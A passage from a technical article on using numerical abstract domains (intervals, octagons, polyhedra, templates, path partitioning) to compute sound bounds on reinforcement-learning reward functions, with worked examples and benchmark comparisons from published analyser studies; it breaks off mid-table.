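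The positive term 0.01·d means that a robot standing still at distance 10 earns 0.1 per step. This term grows as the discount factor falls. If a step changes the distance by at most δ and the distance never exceeds D, with δ no larger than D, the exact range is

[−γδ, γδ + (1 − γ)D].

With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and D = 10, this is [−0.09, 1.09], compared with [−9, 10] for intervals. Octagons have no advantage at γ = 0, because the reward is then just d and its relation to d′ makes no difference. They also lose their advantage if a single step can cross the whole range of d, because the limit on step size then rules out no combination of d and d′.

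Dividing the reward bounds by 1 − γ, as in the first section, gives bounds on the discounted return of [−990, 1000] from the interval result and [−9.9, 19.9] from the octagon result. If the episode never ends, the true discounted return is d₀, which lies in [0, 10]. The octagon bounds are still wider than this because a robot cannot earn 0.199 at every step, since it would have to move closer each time and still be at distance 10.

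### An interval shortcut in ELINA

Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, document the loss from crude assignment rules in ELINA, a library of numerical domains that they regard as the state of the art. Their example starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and runs the following three lines for as long as y ≤ 10:

```
x = x + y
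y = y + 1
x = x - y
```

Each pass lowers x by 1, so x never exceeds 0 at the start of a pass. ELINA's octagon analysis fails to prove this. At one point in the analysis, the octagon before the last line contains x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11 and x − y ≤ −1. The last line assigns x − y to x, so the third constraint already implies that the new x is at most −1. But ELINA computes x − y from the separate intervals for x and y, so it concludes only that the new x is at most 10 − 1 = 9.

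The progress reward is also a difference of two related variables. With ELINA's shortcut, the reward bound would be [−10, 10] even though the octagon contains the limit of 0.1. An analyst who switched from intervals to octagons could easily conclude that octagons don't help with this reward, when the loose bound actually comes from the assignment rule.

ELINA uses the shortcut to save time. The number of linear programs per assignment grows with the number of constraints in the octagon, and an analysis may process the same assignment many times. Gomber and colleagues propose a compromise called AbsEvolve, which starts from the interval result and improves it for as long as the user allows.

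The idea is easiest to see on the shaping reward. Since d − d′ ≤ 0.1, the quantity 0.1 − d + d′ is never negative. Adding any non-negative multiple λ of it to r can therefore only produce something at least as large as r:

r ≤ r + λ(0.1 − d + d′) = (1 − λ)d + (λ − 0.99)d′ + 0.1λ.

Interval arithmetic can bound the right-hand side. For λ between 0 and 0.99, its largest value is 10 − 9.9λ. This equals the interval bound of 10 at λ = 0, falls to 5.05 at λ = 0.5, and reaches the exact bound of 0.199 at λ = 0.99. Beyond 0.99 it rises again. Every choice of λ gives a sound bound, a property called weak duality, so the analyser can safely stop at any time.

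AbsEvolve sets up such a formula for each octagon constraint, with one multiplier per relation between variables. It then adjusts each multiplier by gradient steps in the direction that tightens the bound. Some choices of multipliers give an infinite bound. If a step reaches one, the algorithm moves back toward choices that give a finite bound, and it always keeps the best finite bound found so far. In the ELINA example, the upper bound on x falls from 9 to 6, then 3, then the exact value of −1. For linear assignments, Gomber and colleagues prove that some choice of multipliers always gives the best bound.

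### Treating several lines as one

A perfect rule for each assignment can still give a poor reward bound if the code spreads the calculation over several lines. Suppose a programmer doubles both distances before subtracting them:

```
a = 2*d
b = 2*d_next
r = a - b
```

The true range of r is [−0.2, 0.2]. After the first line, the octagon can record only consequences of a = 2d, such as d ≤ a ≤ d + 10, and not the equality itself. These constraints allow a = 10.1 when d = 0.1 and d′ = 0, although the code would set a to 0.2. Even with a linear program for every line, octagon analysis returns [−10.1, 10.1], compared with [−20, 20] for intervals.

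Substituting the first two lines into the third gives r = 2d − 2d′, and a single linear program over the original octagon then bounds r to [−0.2, 0.2]. AbsEvolve does this substitution automatically for sequences of assignments whose combined effect is linear or quadratic. Writing the single line `r = 2*(d - d_next)` would also avoid the problem. Computing the difference first and multiplying it by 2 in a later line would work too, because the octagon would already bound the difference to [−0.1, 0.1].

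### How much precision the shortcut loses in practice

Gomber and colleagues tested AbsEvolve on 57 benchmark programs from a software verification competition. They compared the computed constraints at 237 program points, using both octagons and zones. Zones are a simpler domain that bounds single variables and differences but not sums. They restricted the main comparison to linear assignments and solved every linear program with Gurobi, a commercial solver, so that they would know the best possible answers.

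| Method | Zones | Octagons |
|---|---|---|
| ELINA | about 20 s | about 20 s |
| AbsEvolve, five gradient steps | 72 s | 111 s |
| A linear program for every bound | 230 s | 350 s |

After five gradient steps, AbsEvolve matched the linear-programming results at all 237 points in about a third of the time linear programming took. A solver based on logical constraints took 56 minutes for octagons and failed to finish 12 programs. Choosing the multipliers at random gave no improvement over taking no gradient steps, so the improvement depends on the gradients.

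At 59 of the 237 points, AbsEvolve's octagon was strictly tighter than ELINA's. At the other 178, ELINA's shortcut lost no precision that a better assignment rule could recover. Part of the gain came from merging lines, which tightened some octagons before the first gradient step. The results give the number of octagons that improved but not the size of the improvements, so it is unclear whether losses as large as the one on the progress reward are typical. The programs come from a suite for testing nonlinear invariants. AbsEvolve's extension to quadratic assignments tightened additional octagons.

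The extra running time matters little for reward code. If a reward function has a few dozen lines and no loops, an analyser processes only a few dozen assignments, once each, and could solve the linear programs exactly without taking too long.

### Evidence that octagons add little

Zheng and Yao (2026) report a discouraging result for octagons in *Analyzing the Analyzers*. They took logical formulas that two analysers of C code had generated from benchmark programs, and computed the smallest interval box, zone and octagon containing all the solutions of each formula. They then counted how many states in each shape satisfied the formula. If 76 of the 100 states in a box satisfy it, the box's precision is 76%.

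Over 2,006 formulas, the mean precision was 76.1% for intervals, 76.6% for zones and 77.2% for octagons. When Zheng and Yao removed one kind of constraint at a time from the octagons, mean precision fell to 24.0% without the bounds on single variables, 76.3% without differences and 76.6% without sums. Octagons were only slightly more precise than intervals and took longer to compute, averaging 18.07 seconds for the smallest octagon and 0.05 seconds for the smallest box, although the medians were much closer, at 0.25 and 0.04 seconds.

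If these results carried over to reward code, octagons would rarely be worth the trouble. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

The formulas describe integers with a fixed number of bits, which wrap around when they overflow. Zheng and Yao give the example of three-bit integers that satisfy x > 0, y > 0 and xy ≤ 6. The smallest box that contains every solution has x and y from 1 to 6. It holds 14 solutions and 22 false states, and the smallest octagon still holds 13 false states. In ordinary arithmetic, every solution satisfies x + y ≤ 7, and adding this constraint would leave only 7 false states. But in three-bit arithmetic the constraint excludes nothing, because no sum can exceed 7. For example, the state x = 6, y = 6 stays in the octagon because its sum, 12, wraps around to 4. Distances in floating point don't wrap around, so octagons don't have this weakness in most reward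 code.

The selection of formulas also matters. Zheng and Yao generated 3,100 formulas and dropped 1,094 because counting their solutions took too long, and the relations between variables may differ in those. Many of the rest seem to involve flags and individual bits. A domain that records only which bits are certainly 0 or 1 reached a mean precision of 85.7%, well above octagons, but it would help little with a distance in metres.

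An average over many formulas also hides large differences between them. For real numbers, precision can be defined as the share of a shape's area that possible states occupy. The pairs of distances that satisfy the 0.1 limit form a narrow strip with area 1.99 inside a square with area 100. By this measure, intervals have a precision of 2% on the progress reward's inputs, and octagons have a precision of 100%. But for a reward that depends only on d, the same octagon bounds the reward no more tightly than the box does. Whether an octagon is worth computing therefore depends on whether the reward combines variables that the octagon relates.

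The comparison also makes intervals look more precise than they would be in an ordinary interval analysis. Zheng and Yao computed each box by optimising over the whole formula, including the relations between variables. If a formula stated that r = d − d′ and that the two distances differ by at most 0.1, their method would return [−0.1, 0.1] as the interval for r. An ordinary interval analysis discards the relation between the distances before the subtraction, and returns [−10, 10].

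## A reward under a shared budget: what polyhedra add and what they cost

An octagon constraint can relate only two variables, so octagons lose precision when a limit applies to three or more at once. Suppose three actuators share one power supply, and their efforts a, b and c are never negative and satisfy a + b + c ≤ 1. One term of the reward is the total effort, a + b + c, whose true range is [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 3, the best octagon gives 1.5, and polyhedra give 1. These figures, like all others below without a named source, are hand calculations.

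Interval analysis bounds each effort separately. The three efforts are nonnegative and share a budget of 1, so each lies in [0, 1], and adding the three intervals gives [0, 3]. The box formed by these intervals contains the point (1, 1, 1), which uses three times the budget.

Because the efforts are non-negative, the budget also limits each pair, so the octagon can hold a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so the total is at most 1.5. No octagon can give a tighter bound, because (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) satisfies every constraint that an octagon can hold here. With n ≥ 2 efforts under the same budget, the upper bounds on the total are n for intervals, n/2 for octagons and 1 for polyhedra.

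A real octagon tool may return an upper bound above 1.5. If the budget is a guard in the code, the tool has to turn a test on three variables into constraints on pairs, which it can do soundly in several ways. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2018), in *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains*, give an example in which two sound rules add constraints on entirely different pairs. A tool that already had a bound of 1 on each effort but kept only a + b ≤ 1 from the budget would return 2. Even with all three pair constraints, Miné's rule of simplifying and then closing the octagon gives 2.5 for the assignment `r = a + b + c`.

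Sometimes the code makes the problem disappear:

```
total = a + b + c
if total <= 1: r = total
```

Here even intervals give the exact range inside the branch, because the guard cuts the range of `total` from [0, 3] to [0, 1]. Intervals fail when the code tests the sum and then recomputes it, or when the budget is an assumption about the inputs. Polyhedra work in all these cases because they can store a + b + c ≤ 1 directly.

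### Constraints and corners

A polyhedron has two descriptions. The constraint form is a list of linear inequalities, which for this budget are a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 1. The generator form lists the vertices (corners) and, if the polyhedron is unbounded, the rays, which are directions in which a point can move forever without leaving. The budget describes a tetrahedron with vertices (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every point in it is a weighted average of these four. For example, (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) is the average with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

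Chernikova's algorithm converts constraints to generators by adding one constraint at a time. Miné describes a simplified version, which we can apply to the budget. With only the three lower limits, the polyhedron has one vertex, the origin, and one ray along each axis. The algorithm then adds a + b + c ≤ 1. The origin satisfies this constraint, so it remains a vertex. Each ray eventually violates the constraint, so the algorithm replaces it with the point where it meets a + b + c = 1, which gives the other three vertices.

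Suppose the reward code then enters a branch with the guard a ≤ 0.4. Only the vertex (1, 0, 0) violates the guard. The algorithm replaces it with the points where its edges to the other three vertices cross a = 0.4: (0.4, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). The polyhedron now has five constraints and six vertices. The same algorithm also converts generators back to constraints, because the two forms are dual.

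### Running reward code on a polyhedron

A linear guard adds one inequality to the constraint form. The basic domain cannot represent strict inequalities, so it treats a < 0.4 as a ≤ 0.4, which adds only boundary points.

For `r = a + b + c`, the analyser first eliminates any old value of r and then adds the equation as two inequalities. In constraint form, it can eliminate a variable with the Fourier–Motzkin method, which combines every upper limit on the variable with every lower limit. Eliminating c from the budget combines c ≤ 1 − a − b with c ≥ 0 and leaves a + b ≤ 1, one of the octagon constraints above. If the assignment uses the old value, as in `r = r - a`, the analyser replaces r by r + a in every constraint. In generator form, it just applies the assignment to each vertex.

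This analysis is exact for linear code over real numbers, so splitting a calculation over several lines does not loosen the bounds. After `r = a + b + c` and `r = r - a`, the polyhedron contains the constraint r = b + c, and the bound on r is the exact [0, 1]. This exactness does not extend to nonlinear expressions, for which the analysis usually falls back on interval arithmetic.

The analyser joins two branches by pooling the vertices and rays of their polyhedra. The result is the convex hull, the smallest polyhedron containing both, which can include points that neither branch produces.

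The last step is to find the smallest and largest reward. Suppose the reward in the branch with a ≤ 0.4 is 3a + b + c. At the six vertices it equals 0, 1, 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.8, so the bound is [0, 1.8]. A linear program gives the same answer without a list of vertices. Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna explain in *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* that an optimum always occurs at a vertex if the polyhedron has vertices and an optimum exists, but the number of vertices can be exponential in the number of constraints. The simplex method visits only some of them and is usually fast. Adding a + b + c ≤ 1 to twice a ≤ 0.4 confirms the upper bound, 3a + b + c ≤ 1.8. The best octagon gives an upper bound of 2.2 for this reward, and intervals give 3.2.

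Most operations are fast in one form and slow in the other, so standard implementations keep both. The table gives the time complexities that Singh and colleagues list for n variables, m constraints and g generators.

| Operation | Time grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Guard | n |
| Intersection of two polyhedra | n·m |
| Linear assignment | n·g |
| Join | n·g |
| Conversion between the forms | exponential in n and g |

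### Where the exponential cost comes from

If n variables each lie in [0, 1] and nothing relates them, the constraint form has 2n inequalities. The generator form has 2ⁿ vertices, because each variable can independently be 0 or 1 at a vertex. With three variables this is an ordinary cube, with 6 constraints and 8 vertices. With 20 variables there are 40 constraints and 1,048,576 vertices. Any algorithm that converts the constraint form to the generator form takes time exponential in n here, because it has to write out every vertex.

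The hypercube contains no relations between variables, so the interval domain can store the same set as 2n numbers. Miné points out that such boxes are frequent in program analysis, so an analyser can spend the full time and memory of polyhedra on variables that gain nothing from them. The budget has a much smaller polyhedral representation, with only n + 1 constraints and n + 1 vertices for n efforts.

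The number of constraints can also grow exponentially. If the efforts can be negative and the budget limits their absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, the polyhedron has only 2n vertices but needs 2ⁿ linear constraints, one for each choice of signs. Three efforts give 6 vertices and 8 constraints, while 20 give 40 vertices and 1,048,576 constraints. A version of the domain that stores only constraints avoids the exponential number of vertices that boxes have, but it still has to store all 2ⁿ constraints here.

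### Splitting the variables into groups

In *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017) reduce the number of vertices needed to represent a box. Their analysis, which is part of ELINA, divides the variables into groups so that no constraint links two groups, and stores a separate polyhedron for each group. Twenty unrelated variables then need 20 × 2 = 40 vertices instead of 1,048,576. The groups change during the analysis, since an assignment such as `r = a + b` puts its three variables in one group. The method loses no precision, and on the larger benchmarks it was two to five orders of magnitude faster than earlier polyhedra implementations.

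In their 2018 paper, Singh and colleagues replaced the hand-built decomposition with a general construction that finds smaller groups of variables. They compared this construction with the 2017 version and with the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), which keeps all variables in one polyhedron. The table shows five of their 13 main benchmarks, all Linux device drivers. The second and third columns are averages over the joins in the analysis.

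| Program | Variables | Largest group | PPL | ELINA, 2017 | ELINA, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_firedtv | 25 | 4 | 331 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| net_fddi_skfp | 88 | 9 | 6,142 s | 9.2 s | 4.4 s |
| usb_core_main0 | 72 | 11 | 4,003 s | 65 s | 29 s |
| net_ppp | 58 | 28 | 10,530 s | 924 s | 891 s |
| mtd_ubi | 59 | 5 | out of memory | 4 s | 1.9 s |

PPL ran out of memory or exceeded the four-hour limit on 8 of the 13 programs. The benchmarks favour decomposition somewhat, because Singh and colleagues selected programs on which PPL needed at least two minutes. The net_ppp row is the most informative for reward code. That program's largest group held about half the variables on average, and decomposition made the analysis only 12 times faster, compared with more than 1,500 times for firewire_firedtv.

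*Faster numeric static analyses with unconstrained variable oracles* (Arceri et al., 2025) reports more recent timings for PPLite, another library with decomposed polyhedra, on 30 Linux drivers. The median analysis took 13 seconds and the longest 390 seconds. In total, polyhedra took roughly nine times as long as intervals. About 76% of the constraints the polyhedra analysis found at loops bounded a single variable, which helps explain why decomposition works so well on this kind of code. The analyser in these experiments, Crab, ignores floating-point variables, so the timings describe integer code. Reward code is mostly floating point, so the same setup would produce no useful bounds for it.

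Decomposition is also less effective on reward code because the final reward is usually a sum of terms that together involve most of the inputs. Once the polyhedron contains r = x₁ + … + x₅₀, all fifty inputs belong to the same group as r, even if nothing related them before. An analyser can avoid this by first bounding each group's contribution and then adding the resulting ranges, which loses no precision because the groups are unrelated. If the code adds the terms one line at a time, the analyser can also drop each input after its last use.

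### Fixing the constraints in advance

Template domains avoid generators. Before the analysis starts, someone chooses a list of linear expressions, the template, and the analysis computes only an upper bound for each. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced this approach for arbitrary linear expressions. Intervals and octagons are special cases, with the templates ±x and ±x ± y.

For the budget, a template could contain −a, −b, −c, a + b + c, r and −r. Bounds on the first four expressions describe the tetrahedron exactly. When the program assigns `r = a + b + c`, one linear program maximises the new r and another minimises it, giving [0, 1]. Joins work as they do for octagons, except that linear programs replace closure. The work per operation therefore grows polynomially with the number of variables and template expressions.

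After each line, the template domain discards any constraint its template can't express. If the next line is `r = r - a`, the constraint that r equals the sum of the efforts is already gone. The domain can use only the bounds [0, 1] on the old r and on a, so it returns [−1, 1], while the full polyhedra domain returns [0, 1]. Adding the expressions r − a and a − r to the template would recover the tighter bound for this program.

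Miné suggests starting with the linear expressions in the program and in the property to be proved. For reward code, these would include any budget check and the linear parts of the reward. He also describes running the program on sample inputs and using statistics to find promising directions. Samples that miss important behaviour can make the bounds looser but not unsound, because the analysis is sound for any template. *Generalizing the Template Polyhedral Domain*, by Colón and Sankaranarayanan, loosens the restriction by keeping the left-hand side of each inequality fixed and allowing program variables with unknown coefficients on the right.

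### Five variables and fifty

With five inputs, polyhedra analysis needs little time or memory. A five-dimensional box has 10 constraints and 32 vertices. Assigning a linear reward adds a sixth coordinate to each vertex but no new vertices, and all the vertices fit in about 1.5 kilobytes. In experiments by Gomber and colleagues, ELINA's polyhedra analysis took 23.2 seconds for 49 small programs, or about half a second each. Those programs contain loops, which most reward functions do not, so analyzing a reward function with five inputs should take well under a second.

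With fifty inputs, the cost depends almost entirely on how the inputs are related. The table counts vertices before the program assigns the reward.

| Limits on fifty non-negative inputs | Constraints | Vertices in one polyhedron | Vertices after decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input at most 1 | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| Ten budgets of 1, each shared by five inputs | 60 | 6.0 × 10⁷ | 60 |
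| One budget of 1 shared by all | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| One budget of 1, and each input at most 0.1 | 101 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |

Storing the first polyhedron whole, at 8 bytes per coordinate, would take about 450 petabytes. Decomposing it leaves 100 vertices to store. Decomposition doesn't help with the polyhedron in the last row, because the budget links all fifty inputs, and setting any ten or fewer inputs to their limit of 0.1 gives a vertex.

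But a linear reward over the last set is still easy to bound, because the constraint form has only 101 inequalities and two linear programs give the exact minimum and maximum. For straight-line linear code with fifty inputs, an analyst can substitute all the assignments into one expression and skip the generator form. If the code has branches that the analyser must join, a template is the safer choice. A template with both limits for each input and for the reward, plus the budget, has 103 expressions, so a guard or an assignment needs at most 103 linear programs.

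### When the coefficients overflow

Polyhedra analysis can also fail because the coefficients in its constraints become too large. Combining two constraints involves multiplying their coefficients, so repeated combinations can produce very large integers even when every program variable stays small. Singh and colleagues ran PPL and ELINA with 64-bit integer coefficients, which can't exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. When a coefficient overflowed, both libraries replaced the polyhedron with top. If this happens after the reward assignment, the reward bound becomes (−∞, +∞).

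On the 13 main benchmarks, this happened 58 times with PPL, 23 times with the 2017 version of ELINA and 21 times with the 2018 version. These counts probably understate the problem, because Singh and colleagues had already excluded programs whose most time-consuming function overflowed in ELINA. Gomber and colleagues got overflow errors from ELINA's polyhedra analysis on 8 of their 57 programs and ran their polyhedra experiments on the other 49. Six of the eight are variants of two programs, `fermat` and `geo`, so the 14% failure rate is a rough guide at best.

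Reward code could trigger the same failure through its weights. The floating-point number closest to 0.1 is exactly 3,602,879,701,896,397 divided by 2⁵⁵. Both integers fit in 64 bits, but the product of two such numerators, about 1.3 × 10³¹, does not. Entering the weight as 1/10 keeps the coefficients small, but the analysis then covers a slightly different program and must allow for the rounding error. Arbitrary-precision integers remove the size limit, and Miné describes this kind of exact rational arithmetic as standard in polyhedra libraries. Exact arithmetic makes each operation slower, which would matter little for a reward function with five inputs.

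## Clipping, absolute values and bonuses: how branches lose precision

Polyhedra analysis is exact for linear code without branches, but reward code often branches, for example to add a bonus near the goal or flip the sign of a negative error. The analyser can lose precision at the guard if it fails to narrow a variable that the guard limits only indirectly. It can lose more at the join, where one description has to cover both paths. Figures without a named source are hand calculations.

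### A test that narrows the wrong variable

Miné, in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, gives a short program that computes the absolute value of x, for x in [−10, 20]:

```
y = x
if y <= 0: y = -x
```

The true range of y is [0, 20], but interval analysis returns [−20, 20]. The guard narrows y to [−10, 0] but leaves x in [−10, 20], because intervals don't record that y is a copy of x. The assignment then puts y in [−20, 10]. On the other path y lies in [0, 20], so joining the two paths gives [−20, 20]. If the reward is the penalty −y, the analysis gives it an upper bound of 20, although it can never be positive.

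Octagons and polyhedra both keep the relation y = x, so the guard also narrows x to [−10, 0]. The assignment then puts y in [0, 10], and the join gives the exact range.

Symbolic constant propagation achieves the same with intervals alone. The analyser records the expression last assigned to each variable and can substitute it wherever the variable occurs. Here it replaces y with x in the test, so the condition x ≤ 0 narrows the interval for x. It must also apply the original test, because y > 0 has to narrow the interval for y on the other path. Astrée, an analyser for avionics code, also applies several versions of each operation and combines the results.

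The method also works on the heating example from the first section, where a = temp − 19 and b = temp − 20. Substitution turns a − b into (temp − 19) − (temp − 20). A second technique, linearisation, then collects the multiples of each variable, so temp cancels and leaves exactly 1. However, some substitutions can lose precision. If x lies in [0, 1] and y = x, then x − 0.5y simplifies to 0.5x, with range [0, 0.5]. Replacing both variables with the interval [0, 1] instead gives the wider range [−0.5, 1], so Miné avoids substituting expressions that contain no variables.

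Miné tested the two techniques together in Astrée. On a program of 70,000 lines, they cut the number of alarms (possible run-time errors that the analyser could not rule out) from 391 to 0. Analysis time fell from 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes, because tighter ranges settled after fewer passes over the program's main loop. The experiment doesn't separate the contributions of the two techniques.

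Symbolic constant propagation helps little with bonuses, because at a join the analyser keeps an expression only if both branches recorded exactly the same one. If one branch adds a bonus and the other does not, the expressions for the reward differ and the analyser discards them.

### Two bonuses that never coincide

Suppose a reward program pays 10 for being very close to the goal and 5 for keeping away from it, perhaps because the programmer left an old term in place:

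```
r = 0
if dist < 0.05: r = r + 10
if dist > 1: r = r + 5
```

When the distance is in [0, 10], the code can return only 0, 5 or 10. No distance earns both bonuses, so the true maximum is 10.

Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 15. After the first `if`, the join puts r in [0, 10] and the distance back in [0, 10], which loses the link between the bonus and a short distance. So when the second guard narrows the distance to [1, 10], r stays in [0, 10], and adding 5 gives [5, 15].

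Polyhedra preserve part of the link. After the first `if`, the possible states form two horizontal segments in the plane of distance and reward. One runs from (0, 10) to (0.05, 10) and the other from (0.05, 0) to (10, 0). Their convex hull also contains everything between them, and its upper edge runs from (0.05, 10) down to (10, 0). At distance 1 this edge has height

10 · (10 − 1)/(10 − 0.05) ≈ 9.05.

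The second guard keeps the part of the hull with distance at least 1, where r is at most 9.05. The second bonus then adds 5, which gives an upper bound of about 14.05. No execution has a reward of 9.05 at distance 1, but the join added that state to the polyhedron.

How much polyhedra help depends on the sizes of the room and the bonuses. If the distance is at most D and the near bonus is B, the upper bound is the larger of B and 5 + B(D − 1)/(D − 0.05). The table gives four cases.

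| Largest distance | Near bonus | True maximum | Intervals | Octagons | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14.05 | 14.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14.05 | 10.13 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 105 | 104.05 | 100 |
| no limit | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Octagons nearly match polyhedra in the first row only because the hull's upper edge happens to slope down at almost 45 degrees. In the third row the edge is much steeper, and by distance 1 it is low enough that the second bonus no longer lifts r above 100. In the last row the edge never drops, so polyhedra do no better than intervals.

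The programmer could remove the problem by writing `elif dist > 1` in the last line. The code would then have three separate branches, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and even interval analysis would bound the reward by [0, 10].

### Following the paths separately

An analyser can get the same result without changing the code by postponing the join. This technique, called path partitioning, keeps a separate description for each combination of branches. The two tests above create four combinations. Taking both branches would require a distance both below 0.05 and above 1, so the analyser discards that path. The other three give 10, 5 and 0, and merging them at the end gives [0, 10]. Intervals are enough here because both tests concern the same variable.

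Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*, note that each split in the analysis at least doubles the computation. A sequence of k conditions can therefore produce 2ᵏ paths, or 1,048,576 for 20 conditions.

Many reward programs stay far below this limit. If all 20 conditions compare the same distance with different thresholds, they cut its range into at most 21 pieces, so an analyser that drops contradictory paths immediately never follows more than 21. Conditions on unrelated variables can be analysed separately. If 20 conditions form ten unrelated pairs, and each pair contributes its own term to the reward, the analyser can follow four paths per pair, 40 in all, and add the ranges of the ten terms. The analysis takes the most computation when a long sequence of conditions all interact and rarely contradict one another.

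Treating a strict inequality as non-strict can also loosen the bound. Suppose the second test were `dist >= 0.05`, so that exactly one of the bonuses applies. If a domain relaxes the first test to dist ≤ 0.05, a distance of exactly 0.05 satisfies both tests, and the upper bound returns to 15 even with separate paths. *An Abstract Domain to Infer Octagonal Constraints with Absolute Value* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by recording whether each bound is strict.

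Joins can also make a bound infinite. Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, describe a program that sets `sgn` to −1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise, then divides x by `sgn` to get the absolute value of x. The join puts `sgn` in [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the usual interval rule for division returns top. Octagons and polyhedra also include the values between −1 and 1. With x in [−10, 10], following the two paths separately gives [0, 10] on each, which is exact.

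Another of their examples resembles a reward curve stored as a table. The code uses a loop to find the segment that contains x, then applies that segment's linear formula. For x between −100 and 0, the true output lies in [−1, −0.5]. Interval analysis returns [−50.5, −0.5] because it applies the formula 0.5x − 0.5 to the whole range, although the code uses it only for x ≥ −1. Rival and Mauborgne recover the exact range by analyzing executions separately according to the number of loop iterations.

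The analyser can also split by state instead of by branch. In state partitioning, it divides the possible states into fixed regions, such as negative and positive x, and keeps one description for each. Miné points out that somebody has to choose suitable regions, whereas path partitioning takes its cases from the program. A third option is to store a list of intervals or polyhedra and append to it at every join, but the list grows quickly, and deciding which entries to merge is difficult.

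Astrée limits the computation needed for path partitioning by splitting at only 10% to 20% of conditionals and merging the paths once keeping them separate is unlikely to help. For example, it splits at an `if` whose outcome affects a later condition. The table shows Rival and Mauborgne's results for four of their six programs, with all partitioning on or off. This includes splits by loop passes and by the values of selected variables.

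| Lines of code | Alarms, off | Alarms, on | Time, off | Time, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 9,500 | 8 | 8 | 87 s | 104 s |
| 226,000 | 5,402 | 0 | 37,274 s | 17,035 s |
| 400,000 | 7,524 | 0 | 34,147 s | 36,480 s |

Analyzing the 226,000-line program took less time with partitioning because its main loop needed 51 passes instead of 282. Reward functions are closer in size to the smallest program, where partitioning didn't change the alarms. But a reward bound depends on the computed range, and alarms are a poor guide to its width. Rival and Mauborgne report that even on that program, the ranges were noticeably less precise without partitioning.

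Chen and colleagues take a different approach, which puts absolute values into the constraints. Their domain extends octagons with bounds such as |x| ≥ 0.1, which describes two separate pieces of the number line. This would help with a reward that divides by an error only after checking that the error is not too small:

```
if abs(err) > 0.1: r = 1 / err
```

If the error is in [−5, 5], the guard |err| ≥ 0.1 restricts it to [−5, −0.1] or [0.1, 5]. The smallest single interval containing both is still [−5, 5], which includes zero, so the division returns top (no bound). An analyser that keeps the two pieces separate can divide by each and bound the quotient by [−10, 10].

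Ordinary octagons raised a false alarm on each of six small tests built around such divisions, while the extended domain raised none. The gains on large programs were modest. With Astrée's own partitioning disabled, the extended domain reduced the number of alarms on three of ten programs, by at most 21 out of 10,980, and the analysis took up to 130% longer. *Linear Absolute Value Relation Analysis* (Chen, Miné and colleagues, 2011) describes a related domain that adds absolute values to polyhedra, with exponential complexity.

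### Clipping by function call and by hand

A clip to [−10, 10] replaces any value below −10 with −10 and any value above 10 with 10. This is equivalent to branching, but the analyser needs no join if it treats the clip as a single operation and clips the interval's two endpoints, as for the pendulum's torque. The resulting interval is exact because a clip is monotone and continuous, so its output takes every value between the clipped endpoints.

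If two values lie in [a, b] and [c, d], interval analysis gives their minimum the range [min(a, c), min(b, d)]. The rule for the maximum replaces each min with max. Both rules are exact when the two values vary independently, but they can give too wide a range when the values are related. For x in [−10, 10], the computed range of min(x, −x) is [−10, 10], but the true range is [−10, 0] because min(x, −x) equals −|x|. Absolute value has an exact rule for x in [a, b]. If a < 0 < b, the range of |x| is [0, max(−a, b)]. Otherwise, it runs from the smaller to the larger of |a| and |b|.

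Clipping bounds the output for any numeric input. Even if the input is top, perhaps because a library call returned an unknown value, the output lies in [−10, 10]. The exception is NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined result such as 0/0, which common clip functions return unchanged.

The same clip written as branches can defeat all three domains:

```
c = r
if r > 10: c = 10
if r < -10: c = -10
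```

If r can be any number, interval analysis returns top for c because the tests narrow r but not its copy c. Octagons and polyhedra keep c = r until the first join, where they lose the lower bound on c. That join includes a state with r = c = −1,000 and one with r = 1,000 and c = 10. Both domains use convex shapes, so the result must also contain the midpoint, r = 0 and c = −495. The second `if` leaves this state unchanged because r is not below −10. More extreme starting values make c arbitrarily low, so the final bound on c is (−∞, 10].

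Limiting r to [−100, 100] makes the bounds finite but still loose. Intervals give [−100, 100] for c and polyhedra give [−50.5, 10]. The analysis recovers [−10, 10] if it follows each path separately and keeps the fact that c = r on the path where no clipping occurs. Plain intervals also give [−10, 10] if the code drops the copy and clips r directly with `if r > 10: r = 10` and `if r < -10: r = -10`. The safest choice is to call a clip function that the analyser supports.

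### What an outer clip hides

Programmers often clip the reward as a last step. TorchRL has a component for this, documented in PyTorch's *RewardClipping*. The component also updates the reward's declared description to match the clip, so programmers don't have to declare the new range separately, as they would in Gym. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework for legged robots, clips on one side only. According to its *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the code adds up the weighted terms and can then restrict the total to positive values. Its *legged robot config* turns this setting on by default.

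A clip at both ends guarantees a finite reward bound, and with it a finite bound on the discounted return. But the bound after the clip then says little about the terms inside. Consider an invented walking reward with three terms:

```
height = min(100 * body_height, 5)
energy = -0.01 * torque**2
r = clip(height + tracking + energy, -10, 10)
```

Let the body height lie in [0.1, 0.5] metres, the tracking term in [0, 2] and the torque in [−200, 200].

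| Quantity | Before its clip or minimum | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height term | [10, 50] | [5, 5] |
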